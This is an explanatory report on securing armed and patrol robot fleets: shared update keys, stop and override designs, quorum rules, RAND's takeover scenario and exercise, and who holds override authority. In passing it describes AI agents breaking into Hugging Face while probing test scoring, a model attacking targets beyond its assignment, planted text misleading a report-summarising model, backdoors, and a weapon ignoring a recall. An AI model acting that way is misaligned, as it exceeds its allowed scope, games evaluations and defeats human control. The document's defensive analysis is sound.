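Most armed machines in service don't seem to run on chat models. The AI in a drone or gun turret typically has a narrower job, such as finding vehicles in a video, and doesn't take instructions in English. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Russia's Lancet attack drone, which reportedly uses AI for targeting, among the deployed systems. The language models it lists, America's Defense Llama and China's ChatBIT,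 are command tools that developers had demonstrated but not deployed by 2024.

If so, several of these attacks don't apply. An attacker can't manipulate a vehicle detector with a film script, and Burbano and colleagues say that written commands on signs work only on models that understand language.

Software built for a narrow task can misread images. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier research in which patterns stuck on objects, including stop signs, reliably fooled image-recognition programs. The Chinese robot dog that fires a net when it detects a knife could, in principle, be fooled in a similar way. An attacker could also create a backdoor by tampering with the training images. Even without an attacker, a model that learned to spot vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert.

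Language models can also affect a weapon's use indirectly. If a model summarises reports for a commander, a sentence planted in one report could lead the commander to give a bad order, which the crew would carry out even though their equipment was secure.

The objection is weakest for unarmed police and patrol robots, some of which already come with a chat model. One is the Go2, the robot dog that Nottinghamshire Police began testing. An owner who only needs a robot to walk a fixed route can avoid most of the risk from spoken requests and signs by choosing one that doesn't take instructions in ordinary language.

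## How one breach can reach a whole fleet

An intruder who guesses one patrol robot's password controls only that robot, but one who steals the key the maker uses to mark updates as genuine may be able to control every robot of that model. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many machines fail at once because they share a part, a key or a piece of software. Robots in a fleet share a lot because owners tend to buy one model, run it from one server and get updates from one maker.

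### One key for 100 robots

Suppose a company owns 100 guard robots, and each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If the breaches are independent, so that one makes no other more likely, the company loses on average

100 × 0.01 = 1 robot a year

The fleet loses no robots in 37% of years (0.99^100) and five or more in about one year in 300. The chance of losing all 100 in the same year is 0.01^100 (a decimal point followed by 199 zeros and a one), so in practice it never happens.

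Now suppose an intruder can take over these robots only with the maker's update key, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals it. The average loss is still one robot a year, since 1% of 100 is one. But each year the company now has a 99% chance of losing no robots and a 1% chance of losing all 100. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

At a guarded site, whether robots misbehave one at a time or all at once matters more than the average number that misbehave. If one robot in a fleet of 100 misbehaves, the other 99 can cover its route and film what it is doing, but if an intruder takes over all 100, the owner has no robots left to send and the intruder also controls the video.

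The 1% figures are invented, since nobody seems to have published the rate at which intruders take over robots. A real fleet faces both risks, because each robot has its own weak points in addition to the shared key.

### How a bad update gets in

To sign an update, the maker runs the file and a secret key through a calculation that produces a digital signature. Each robot stores a matching public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to create one. If the signature is valid, the robot installs the file. Someone who steals the secret key can therefore sign any file, but they still have to deliver it to the robots, for example by breaking into the update server or the owner's network.

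Makers can keep the key in a device that signs files but never reveals the key, so nobody can copy it. This doesn't help if an intruder tampers with the software before the maker signs it. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had done this to Orion, a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the tampered update, which carried a genuine signature. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, apparently chosen from the many more they could have reached.

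A faulty shared update can also make many machines fail together, without any attacker. In July 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had sent it to everyone at once, and later promised to release such updates in stages.

Neither case involved robots, but robots get their software in much the same way. Robots can also share weaknesses unrelated to the update key. For example, the Unitree flaw lets one robot infect another over Bluetooth, and a hidden behaviour in an AI model would be present in every robot that runs the model.

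### What the protections buy and what they cost

An owner can spread the risk or reduce it. The table compares several protections for the same 100 robots, assuming each key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year and thefts are independent.

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing any robots | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches, no shared key | 1 robot | 63% | Practically zero |
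| One shared key | 1 robot | 1% | 1% |
| One shared key, staged updates | 0.24 robots | 1% | 0.2% |
| Ten keys, each for 10 robots | 1 robot | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| Two suppliers, 50 robots each | 1 robot | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two keys needed for every update | 0.01 robots | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With staged updates, staff install new software on five robots and watch them for a week before updating the rest. The table assumes an 80% chance that they notice a malicious update in that time. The average loss is then 0.01 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 0.24 robots. Staging also delays genuine updates, so the other 95 robots run for an extra week with any flaw the update was meant to fix. An attacker can defeat the trial with software that behaves well for a month. Staging also only works if the owner controls delivery, because a thief who can reach the robots directly can bypass the trial.

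Separate keys prevent a single theft from exposing the whole fleet, but they give thieves more keys to steal. With ten keys, the chance of losing some robots rises from 1% to 9.6%. That is a good trade for unarmed guards, because the other 90 robots can cover for the ten that are lost. It may be a bad one for armed robots, since ten hijacked rifles could be enough for a massacre. The maker also has to sign every update ten times and store the keys in different places, with different people in charge of them. If half the risk to each key comes from something that would expose all ten, such as an engineer who can open every safe, the chance of losing the whole fleet is still about 0.5%.

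Buying from two suppliers has a similar effect, and it also protects against a supplier that turns hostile. But it requires two stocks of spare parts, two training courses and two sets of updates to test. The suppliers may be less independent than they look if both use the same chip, software framework or AI model. If one server directs all the robots, an intruder who controls that server can direct the robots from both suppliers.

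Requiring two keys for every update, one held by the maker and one by the owner, gives the best result in the table. A thief then needs both, and the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. However, an urgent fix has to wait for both parties, and losing either key could leave the fleet with no way to update. The owner's signature also adds little if staff approve whatever the maker sends.

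### RAND's catastrophe scenario

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) extend this problem from one owner's fleet to a whole country in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They worry that millions of robots, self-driving cars and drones might be "one software update or hack away" from working for an enemy. In their main example, robots and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked vehicles block the roads that emergency services need, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Repairs might be slow because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

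The scenario assumes that robots become very common and that many of them share a weakness. The worst version also requires robots that move well, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive, and don't estimate how likely an attack is.

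Some parts of the scenario are much easier to carry out than others. An attacker with access to a fleet of cars could block a motorway by ordering them to stop, and wouldn't need AGI to do it. Using explosives is harder because somebody has to obtain them and load them onto the robots, which a software update can't do alone. An attacker who took over robots that already carry rifles could skip this step, which is a good reason to treat armed fleets more strictly than cargo or patrol fleets.

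RAND's recommendations start with safe design and ordinary cybersecurity. The paper then lists rules that a government might impose on mobile robots, including:

- no AGI in the software that controls the robot's movements
- no wireless reception except from authorised controllers
- software updates only while the robot is parked and wired to an authorised charging station
- a receiver that makes the robot keep away from marked areas, such as refineries
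- a receiver for a safe-shutdown command, with avoiding people as the highest priority

The ban on wireless reception would block attacks that spread over Bluetooth. Wired updates would stop a stranger from sending software over the air, and an owner could watch the first few updated robots before connecting the others. But the charging station would pass on a malicious update that carried a genuine signature. If the robots charge every night, the whole fleet could have it by morning. A thief with a transmitter might also use the keep-away signal to clear guard robots from a fence, and an already compromised robot might ignore the signal.

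RAND would allow AGI to produce the narrower software that runs on a robot, provided a human authorises and supervises the work. That person would then have to find any harmful behaviour the AGI had hidden in the software, and current methods for detecting it are poor.

The advice on sensitive sites is stricter. Even a floor-cleaning robot might need extra rules on a military base, and Vermeer and colleagues would ban robots from places such as military command centres and the Oval Office, where the labour saved is small compared with the risk of spying and sabotage. They would also ban the sale of armed, AGI-enabled, general-purpose robots for any civilian use, even if armies may have them. They suggest that governments could ban weapons on all civilian and commercial robots. That would cover armed robots guarding a private data centre, but it is less clear whether police robots would count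 as civilian.

RAND doesn't propose keeping robots out of all power stations and data centres, which are less sensitive than the Oval Office. But the underlying principle still helps their owners, who should buy robots with only the abilities the job needs. A robot that checks transformers for overheating needs a thermal camera, but not hands, a gun or the authority to open the gate.

Vermeer and colleagues find few such restrictions without drawbacks, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Inspectors would also struggle to check millions of machines, and a maker could meet the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose.

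### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that started in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

In the opening turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and taken control of factories, and nobody knows what they want.

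Each run had different players, 50 in all.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

About a third of the participants had worked in government, and only the last run was made up entirely of people who had. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the results partly show what people who study AI policy think officials should do.

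The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily ask China for close cooperation while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess in the opening turn could have ruled out the best response in the next. Fear of further attacks also made players favour more aggressive action before they knew who was responsible.

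They did agree on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. They had no list of which machines were in use or most vulnerable. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. Some players thought a shutdown switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, because an attacker might control the software. In two runs, players also raised security and civil rights concerns about the government being able to switch off so many private products.

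By the second turn, players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed over whether to encourage people to destroy suspicious machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed for recovery.

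An exercise like this shows how people respond to an attack, but not how likely one is. RAND scripted the attack, including the number of deaths, and deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. The doubts about shutdown are the most useful result, because they concern abilities that the government either has or lacks today. An owner of 100 robots can ask the same questions, starting with whether anyone has a complete list of the machines and who could stop them.

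### Who could attack a whole fleet

**A hostile state** has the strongest combination of skill, money and patience. The SolarWinds attack shows that state hackers can get into thousands of organisations through one supplier. A state might also keep its access secret for years and use it only in a war, since an early attack would lead owners to replace the compromised software. In their table of attackers, Vermeer and colleagues list the worst outcomes only for states, though they think an organised group might cause several mass-casualty events and an individual might cause one.

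**A supplier** already holds the update key, so it doesn't have to break in. It has a strong commercial reason not to misuse the key, because few customers would buy from it again if it did. But a government could order the supplier to cooperate, or the supplier could carelessly let somebody else in. Concern focuses on China partly because of its market share. Unitree and AgiBot, the two largest Chinese makers, each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla, Figure AI and Agility together shipped about 450, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA boją się chińskich robotów. Zapadła przełomowa decyzja*. A buyer outside the United States might reasonably have the same concerns about an American supplier.

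**An insider** needs fewer resources than any other attacker. A single engineer on the team that signs updates could reach as many robots as a foreign intelligence service could, while a site administrator could usually reach only that site's fleet. Requiring two people to approve each update costs little and protects against one disloyal employee, but not against an employer that orders both to sign.

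**An AI system** is a less speculative attacker now than when RAND published its two reports. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

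The UK AI Security Institute has also tested whether AI models attack simulated networks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of the OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through a supplier's software. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

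Neither case involved robots, but together they suggest that AI agents can break into a real company without orders, and that some can carry out the kind of attack that would reach a maker's customers. To take over a robot fleet, an agent would also have to get past the signing key and write control software that works on the machines. Nobody has shown an AI system doing all of this. For the next few years, people who use AI to find flaws faster seem a more likely threat than an AI trying to take control of a robot army for itself, and the same protections work against both.

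### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

The US government has responded mainly by restricting where robots come from. Almost any product that emits radio waves needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can sell it in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which blocks new authorisations. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, according to an FCC fact sheet. The FCC cited a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such devices to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The same decision restricted foreign-made power inverters, which connect batteries and solar panels to the grid, partly because foreign firms might be able to switch the inverters off.

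The rule applies to all foreign countries, but lawyers widely understand it to target China, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. The Pentagon can exempt a robot or a whole class of robots. Applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. By late October, the Pentagon had cleared machines from several makers, including one company's robotic floor cleaner and a South Korean firm's entire class of automated guided vehicles, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that more exemptions had followed by 2 November.

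The ban does little about robots already on the market. Companies can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before July, as long as they don't change them without permission. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports the first waiver for changes to robot hardware, which the FCC granted to Intel on 22 October for vehicles in its factories. The FCC could revoke older authorisations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, but the July measures applied only to unreleased models.

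Makers can also keep sending software updates to authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, so robots already in use stay connected to suppliers the government distrusts. Stopping the updates would leave known flaws unrepaired, so the FCC had no good option.

Congress is considering narrower bans on government use. In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the military from using Chinese humanoid robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). Section 163 covers buying, leasing and operating humanoids linked to China, Russia, Iran and other foreign adversaries. VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* reported that the section left out robot dogs and commercial sales,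 which an earlier proposal had addressed. The FCC covered both within days. Negotiators had not released the bill's final text by early December, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland), so the robot clause was not yet law.

The US Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would go further by barring all federal agencies from buying or operating certain unmanned ground vehicles. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chuck Schumer introduced it in March to keep out machines made by foreign adversaries, particularly China. In April 2026, the tracking site ModernAction listed both the Senate bill and a House version as still in committee.

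None of these measures would stop a city police force or a private data centre from using a Chinese robot it already owns. They also don't require separate keys or staged updates, so 100 American robots that depend on one key would still have the same 1% chance of failing together. The restrictions may make it harder to mix suppliers, because they remove some of the cheapest ones. Rzeczpospolita reports that Chinese humanoids often cost less than $16,000 to $20,000, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for Western ones.

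## How stop and override commands work and fail

The players in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down the hijacked machines but doubted that they could. A stop command may have to pass through the same radio and computer that an intruder has taken over, which is one reason for doubt. Designers have five main ways to stop a robot or its gun, and a jammed link, a compromised computer and a stolen key affect each one differently.

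### Five ways to stop a robot

The simplest stop control is **a button on the machine**. Spot has one at the rear that cuts power to its motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. If a button breaks the circuit directly, a jammer can't block it and an intruder in the onboard computer can't override it. But somebody has to reach the robot to press it, and approaching an armed robot that is out of control could be fatal.

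Stops also differ in what they switch off. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a robot with two stops. A wireless stop makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the base, so that people can push the robot by hand. A button on the robot disconnects the battery, shutting down everything, including the sensors and computer. On an armed robot, the stop must also cut the firing circuit, because a gun with its own power supply could still fire after the motors stop.

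**A remote stop** sends the order by radio. *Athena* (2026) reports on a tracked rescue robot whose developers switched its remote stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, including behind a pillar and through the wall of a building. The stop worked reliably, and at worst the delay doubled a person's normal reaction time. However, the tests covered distances of only up to 12 metres and did not include jamming.

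Ideally, a remote stop bypasses the robot's computer. The research vehicle in *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) has a relay that interrupts the throttle signal, and a handheld transmitter controls the relay over a separate radio link. An intruder in the vehicle's computer couldn't block the stop command, but someone jamming the radio link could.

A robot that never receives the stop command may carry on with its last order. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes this happening by accident. If a robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived, its motor controller would keep executing the previous command. The researchers added a watchdog, a timer that shuts down the motors after one second without a signal, and required the operator to hold down a button for as long as the robot was moving.

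**Permission that expires** unless someone renews it works on the same principle. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that the owner of a Spot robot lists which devices must check in with it and how often. At each check-in the robot gives the device a number, which the device must send back with every binary 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. If any device misses its deadline, the robot turns off its motors. A device can also order the robot to turn them off, either immediately, which makes it drop, or after it has sat down.

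Reversing the digits requires no password or key, so a correct reply shows only that a device is running and connected. Spot's other protections have to establish whose device it is. Since version 3.3 of the software, owners can run Spot without this service.

A watchdog detects when the onboard computer stops sending messages, but an intruder who controls that computer can keep sending normal ones. Putting the check in separate electronics is therefore safer. The robot maker Husarion uses an emergency unit that stops the motors if messages from the computer stop. A physical switch determines whether software can change the state of the emergency stop, and an intruder on the network can't flip that switch.

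*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises another possibility: a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" might treat a recall as contrary to its mission and ignore it. This scenario is hypothetical and requires software that can weigh a recall against its other orders. Even then, the software could not override a relay that cuts the firing circuit.

**A physical block on the weapon**, such as a locked bolt or a hand-operated switch in the firing circuit, stops it from firing whatever the software does, but only until a guard removes the block. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible in an operation.

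**Self-deactivation** needs no message. A timer could disconnect a gun at dawn, for example. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes that a weapon disarm itself if non-combatants capture it and destroy itself if the enemy does. The weapon would have to tell the two groups apart, and an explosive charge would add a hazard at a site with staff and transformers. A timer is simpler, but the gun remains dangerous until the time runs out.

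| Design | If the link is jammed | If the computer is compromised | If the stop key is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | Works | Works if it cuts the power directly | There is no key, so anyone nearby can press it |
| Remote stop | Never arrives | Works if it bypasses the computer | Thief can stop the robot from a distance |
| Expiring permission | Robot stops when permission runs out | Works if separate electronics check it | Thief can stop the robot or keep renewing its permission |
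| Physical block | Gun stays blocked | Gun stays blocked | Thief still has to reach the gun to unblock it |
| Self-deactivation | Works | Works if the timer is separate | Thief may be able to reset the timer, if it accepts a key |

### The stop command as a target

Anyone who can switch off all of a site's robots can leave it unguarded. If the robots run on expiring permission, a burglar can shut them down without a key by jamming the check-ins. Loading a new list of devices onto Spot removes the old ones and cuts power to its motors, so anyone who can change the list can stop the robot. The AutoRally vehicles can all be halted at once from a single box. That is useful on a test track, but a thief with such a box could disable every robot at a site.

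The US Air Force rejected a stop command for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might learn to use it. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by remote control if the missile flew off course. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who reports that Strategic Air Command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon.

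Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that designers could manage the risk of an enemy guessing a missile's stop code. The code would be a random string of 32 binary digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 guesses, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding the code.

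Codes are harder to protect from theft than from guessing. Frankel acknowledged that nobody could eliminate the risk of espionage, and that storing many codes in one place could expose a large part of the arsenal. He suggested keeping the codes at separate centres, or splitting each code so that a thief would need pieces from several centres. He also suggested separating the power to launch from the power to destroy, except among those with the authority to order a launch.

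The owner of a guarded site could likewise give each group of robots its own stop key, although staff would then have to send several commands in an emergency. Limiting what a stop does would probably help more. A stop that disables the rifles but leaves the cameras and alarms running is much less useful to a burglar. Each stop should also alert human guards over a line that doesn't pass through the robots' server.

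### When an armed guard loses contact

The Department of Defense guide says designers should give an unmanned system a preset safe state for serious failures, but which state is safe depends on the task. For example, the guide considers an armed weapon unsafe while crews are transporting it, but safe "(except to the enemy)" when it is engaging a target. The designer of a guard robot therefore has to choose a safe state that suits guard duty.

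| Fallback state | Main danger for an armed guard |
|---|---|
| Stop and switch off | A jammer leaves the site unwatched, and the robot may block a gate |
| Return to the garage | A jammer clears the fence, and an armed robot drives past people with no supervisor |
| Hold fire but keep watching | Intruders can walk past, and the video may not reach anyone |
| Carry on, including firing | Nobody can call off a mistake |

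If a robot guarding a power station or data centre loses its control link, the best default seems to be to hold fire and keep watching. A jammer then can't cause a shooting or switch off the cameras. The robot can record what it sees and sound a siren, but a person still has to respond. If the nearest human guard is half an hour away, the site has no armed protection for that half hour.

Returning makes more sense for an unarmed robot that might otherwise get stuck. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* mentions an auto-return service for Spot. Carrying on makes sense mainly in battle.

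The designer must also decide how long the robot should wait before it assumes the link has failed. *Athena*'s limit is 300 milliseconds. A machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute would fire three rounds in that time, and ten during the one-second delay in *Field Notes*. Spot's service accepts a limit of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, which would be far too long for stopping a gun. But a very short limit stops the robot whenever the radio signal fades. A designer could give the gun 300 milliseconds and the wheels several seconds, so that a brief fade interrupts only the shooting.

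If the gun becomes live again automatically when the link is restored, it could fire before anyone has checked what happened. If it stays off until a person resets it, as the Department of Energy requires for its remotely operated guns, an attacker can disable it for much longer than the jamming lasts. The second risk is usually easier to accept, provided someone is available to do the reset.

### How many people should approve a command

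A quorum rule makes a command take effect only if enough designated people approve it. In an illustrative example, three people hold keys. Each key has a 1% chance of being stolen over a year, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. All these events are independent.

If the rule requires two approvals, a thief needs at least two keys. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

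The owner fails to act if at least two holders are unreachable:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Approvals needed | Chance of a false command | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 27% |

The number of approvals a command should require depends on how harmful a false command would be compared with a failure to act. Suppose the owner has a real need to give the command once a year. Requiring a second approval lowers the chance of a false command by about 2.9 percentage points and raises the chance of a failure to act by 2.7, so it is worth having if a false command would do about as much harm as a failure to act, or more. A third approval lowers the chance of a false command by only another 0.03 points and raises the chance of a failure to act by 24, so it is worth having only if a false command would be more than 800 times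 as harmful as a failure to act.

One approval should be enough to order the guns to stop firing, but two are better for an order to fire. If hijacked guns are shooting at staff, failing to stop them could kill many people, whereas a false stop order only stops the guns from firing for a while. A false order to fire could kill innocent people, while failing to give a genuine one usually still leaves walls, locks and human guards in the attackers' way.

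The argument for requiring only one person's approval to stop the machines is weaker if a wrongful stop also does serious harm. Suppose remotely operated guns protect a store of nuclear material, and human guards need ten minutes to arrive. A thief with one stop key could disable the guns while accomplices cut through the fence. A wrongful stop might then be as bad as a failed one, and there would no longer be a reason to prefer a single approval.

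The owner could let one person stop the guns for two minutes and require a second person to extend the stop or repeat it soon afterwards. This limits what a thief gains. But if the guns are hijacked and neither of the other holders can be reached, which has a 1% chance here, the guns will come back on after two minutes. The guns could instead stay off until two people restore them, which is safer against hijackers but gives burglars more time, so neither design is right for every site.

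The second option suits a data centre with guards on site, while the first may suit a store where burglars could do lasting harm within minutes. Switching off the cameras and patrols should require two approvals at either site, because switching them off rarely saves anyone from being shot.

The calculation also assumes that the keys and their holders are independent. If one theft can expose all the keys, for example because they are kept in the same office, much of the protection is lost, as with a maker's update keys. A failed telephone network could also make all three holders unreachable at once.

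Human checks can fail together too. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes how a US bomber carried six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake in 2007. Five checks should have caught the error. If each check independently missed one error in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But the handlers used an outdated schedule, the ground crew didn't look closely at the warheads, and nobody checked the identification numbers that the driver called in. Anderson attributes the failures to people slacking off when they rely on others to check.

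### Lessons from nuclear weapon locks

In the 1960s President Kennedy ordered technical controls on about 7,000 US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The resulting locks, called permissive action links, require a code before the weapon will arm, so having the weapon isn't enough to use it. US designers came to require three conditions for a detonation: the president or a lawful successor must authorise it, the weapon must sense the right surroundings, such as the weightlessness of a missile in flight, and the officer in command must clearly order its use.

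A guard robot's gun could similarly be designed to fire only if two people have enabled it, a sensor in the ground confirms that the robot is inside the fence, and an operator pulls the trigger. An intruder with the operator's password would then meet only the last condition.

Nuclear planners also needed a way to share control in case an attack killed the people who held the codes. This need helped inspire secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. Suppose the code is 7. The designer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't work out the code, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers. The full code is still present on the computer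 that combines the points, so an intruder there could steal it.

Locks can also make a weapon unusable when its owner needs it. Officers on British missile submarines can fire without a code from outside if they agree among themselves, because an attack might leave nobody alive to send one. Military resistance slowed the adoption of US locks, and about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks twenty years after development began. Guards who fear being unable to shoot might similarly leave the key in a robot's weapon lock.

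Some nuclear locks permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. That is sensible for a stolen bomb, but on a guard robot it would let a vandal disable the gun by typing random numbers. A short delay after each wrong code would be safer.

The locks mainly protect weapons in transport and storage, according to War on the Rocks, a US defence website. They can't recall a missile after launch. Similarly, if a guard robot's owner unlocks its gun for a whole night shift, the lock gives no protection until morning, so each approval to fire should expire after a few minutes.

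## Who holds override authority

Override authority can mean the legal right to stop a robot, the practical ability to do it, or both. A judge may have the right but no way to reach the machine, while an engineer at a satellite company may be able to cut its link but have no right to do so. Anyone with only the legal right needs help from someone who can stop the robot, and getting that help takes time.

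### From the console to the courtroom

The operator can usually stop a robot fastest, by letting go of the controls or pressing a button. The commander supervises the operator, and a log of commands lets others check both of them later. If the operator collapses, a robot whose permission expires unless renewed will stop on its own. Coercion is harder to handle, because someone who threatens the operator with a gun can do everything the console allows. One solution is a duress code, a second password that appears to work normally but disables the rifles and alerts other guards. If the operator starts shooting unlawfully, someone else must be able to lock the account at once.

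A commander or police chief can order the operator to stop, or have an administrator revoke the operator's access. Superiors, city officials and courts check commanders, but mostly afterwards. A deputy who takes over when the chief is unreachable needs working keys as well as formal authority. The operator can refuse an order that is unlawful or that the chief gives under threat, but this check is missing if the chief can control the robots from his own console.

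An elected leader may have the highest legal authority over an army or police force but seldom has direct control of its robots. An order to stop passes through several people, which can take minutes or hours. Leaders are checked by legislatures, courts, voters and officials who refuse unlawful orders. Most countries have rules on who takes over if a leader dies, but the people at the consoles still need to recognise the successor's orders as genuine and to tell when a captured leader is speaking under threat.

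The owner of a data centre can order human guards to lock up their rifles. But if a security company runs robot patrols from another city, the owner may have no stop button, and the company's night staff may have one but no permission to use it. The contract should let the staff stop the robots on their own judgement, in case they can't reach the owner. If an owner uses armed robots to keep safety inspectors out, or is threatened into doing so, the police will need their own way to stop the machines.

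A manufacturer can change all its robots through an update, or refuse to repair them. It can stop a robot during an incident only if it has kept remote access, which also gives intruders a way in. Contracts and regulators constrain manufacturers, but a government can force one to misuse its access. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to sign software fixes. A third party could hold a copy of the update key for that case, although the copy could also be stolen.

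An AI supplier's power depends on where its model runs. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can suspend a customer's account. If a copy runs on the customer's computers, the supplier may not see how the customer uses it, and the supplier's influence comes mainly from how it trained the model and whether it will provide the next version. Customers can check a supplier by testing every version, and can keep a second supplier ready in case the first fails, breaks the law or gives in to threats.

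A network provider can cut a robot's link, which puts the robot into its fallback state, but the provider normally can't steer a robot that authenticates its commands. Contracts and telecoms regulators limit what providers can do. An owner with a second network can keep the robot connected if the first one fails or someone forces its provider to cut service.

Courts and legislatures have strong legal powers over robots, but they cannot shut the machines down themselves and depend on other people to obey their orders. A judge can forbid a use of robots within hours in an urgent case, and a legislature can ban it or refuse to pay for it. Higher courts can reverse a judge, while voters and courts check legislatures. Judges and legislators may be unable to act at all if armed machines keep them out of their buildings.

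### SpaceX and Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how much power a network provider can have. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for access to Starlink, the satellite network run by Musk's company SpaceX. Musk switched it on within hours, and Ukraine's army soon depended on it.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and they lost their Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying coverage was already off there and Musk had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said US sanctions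 barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval.

A later allegation is more serious because it involves withdrawing service that troops were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had coverage cut over parts of the front during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Troops lost communications, and an attempt to surround Russian forces stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

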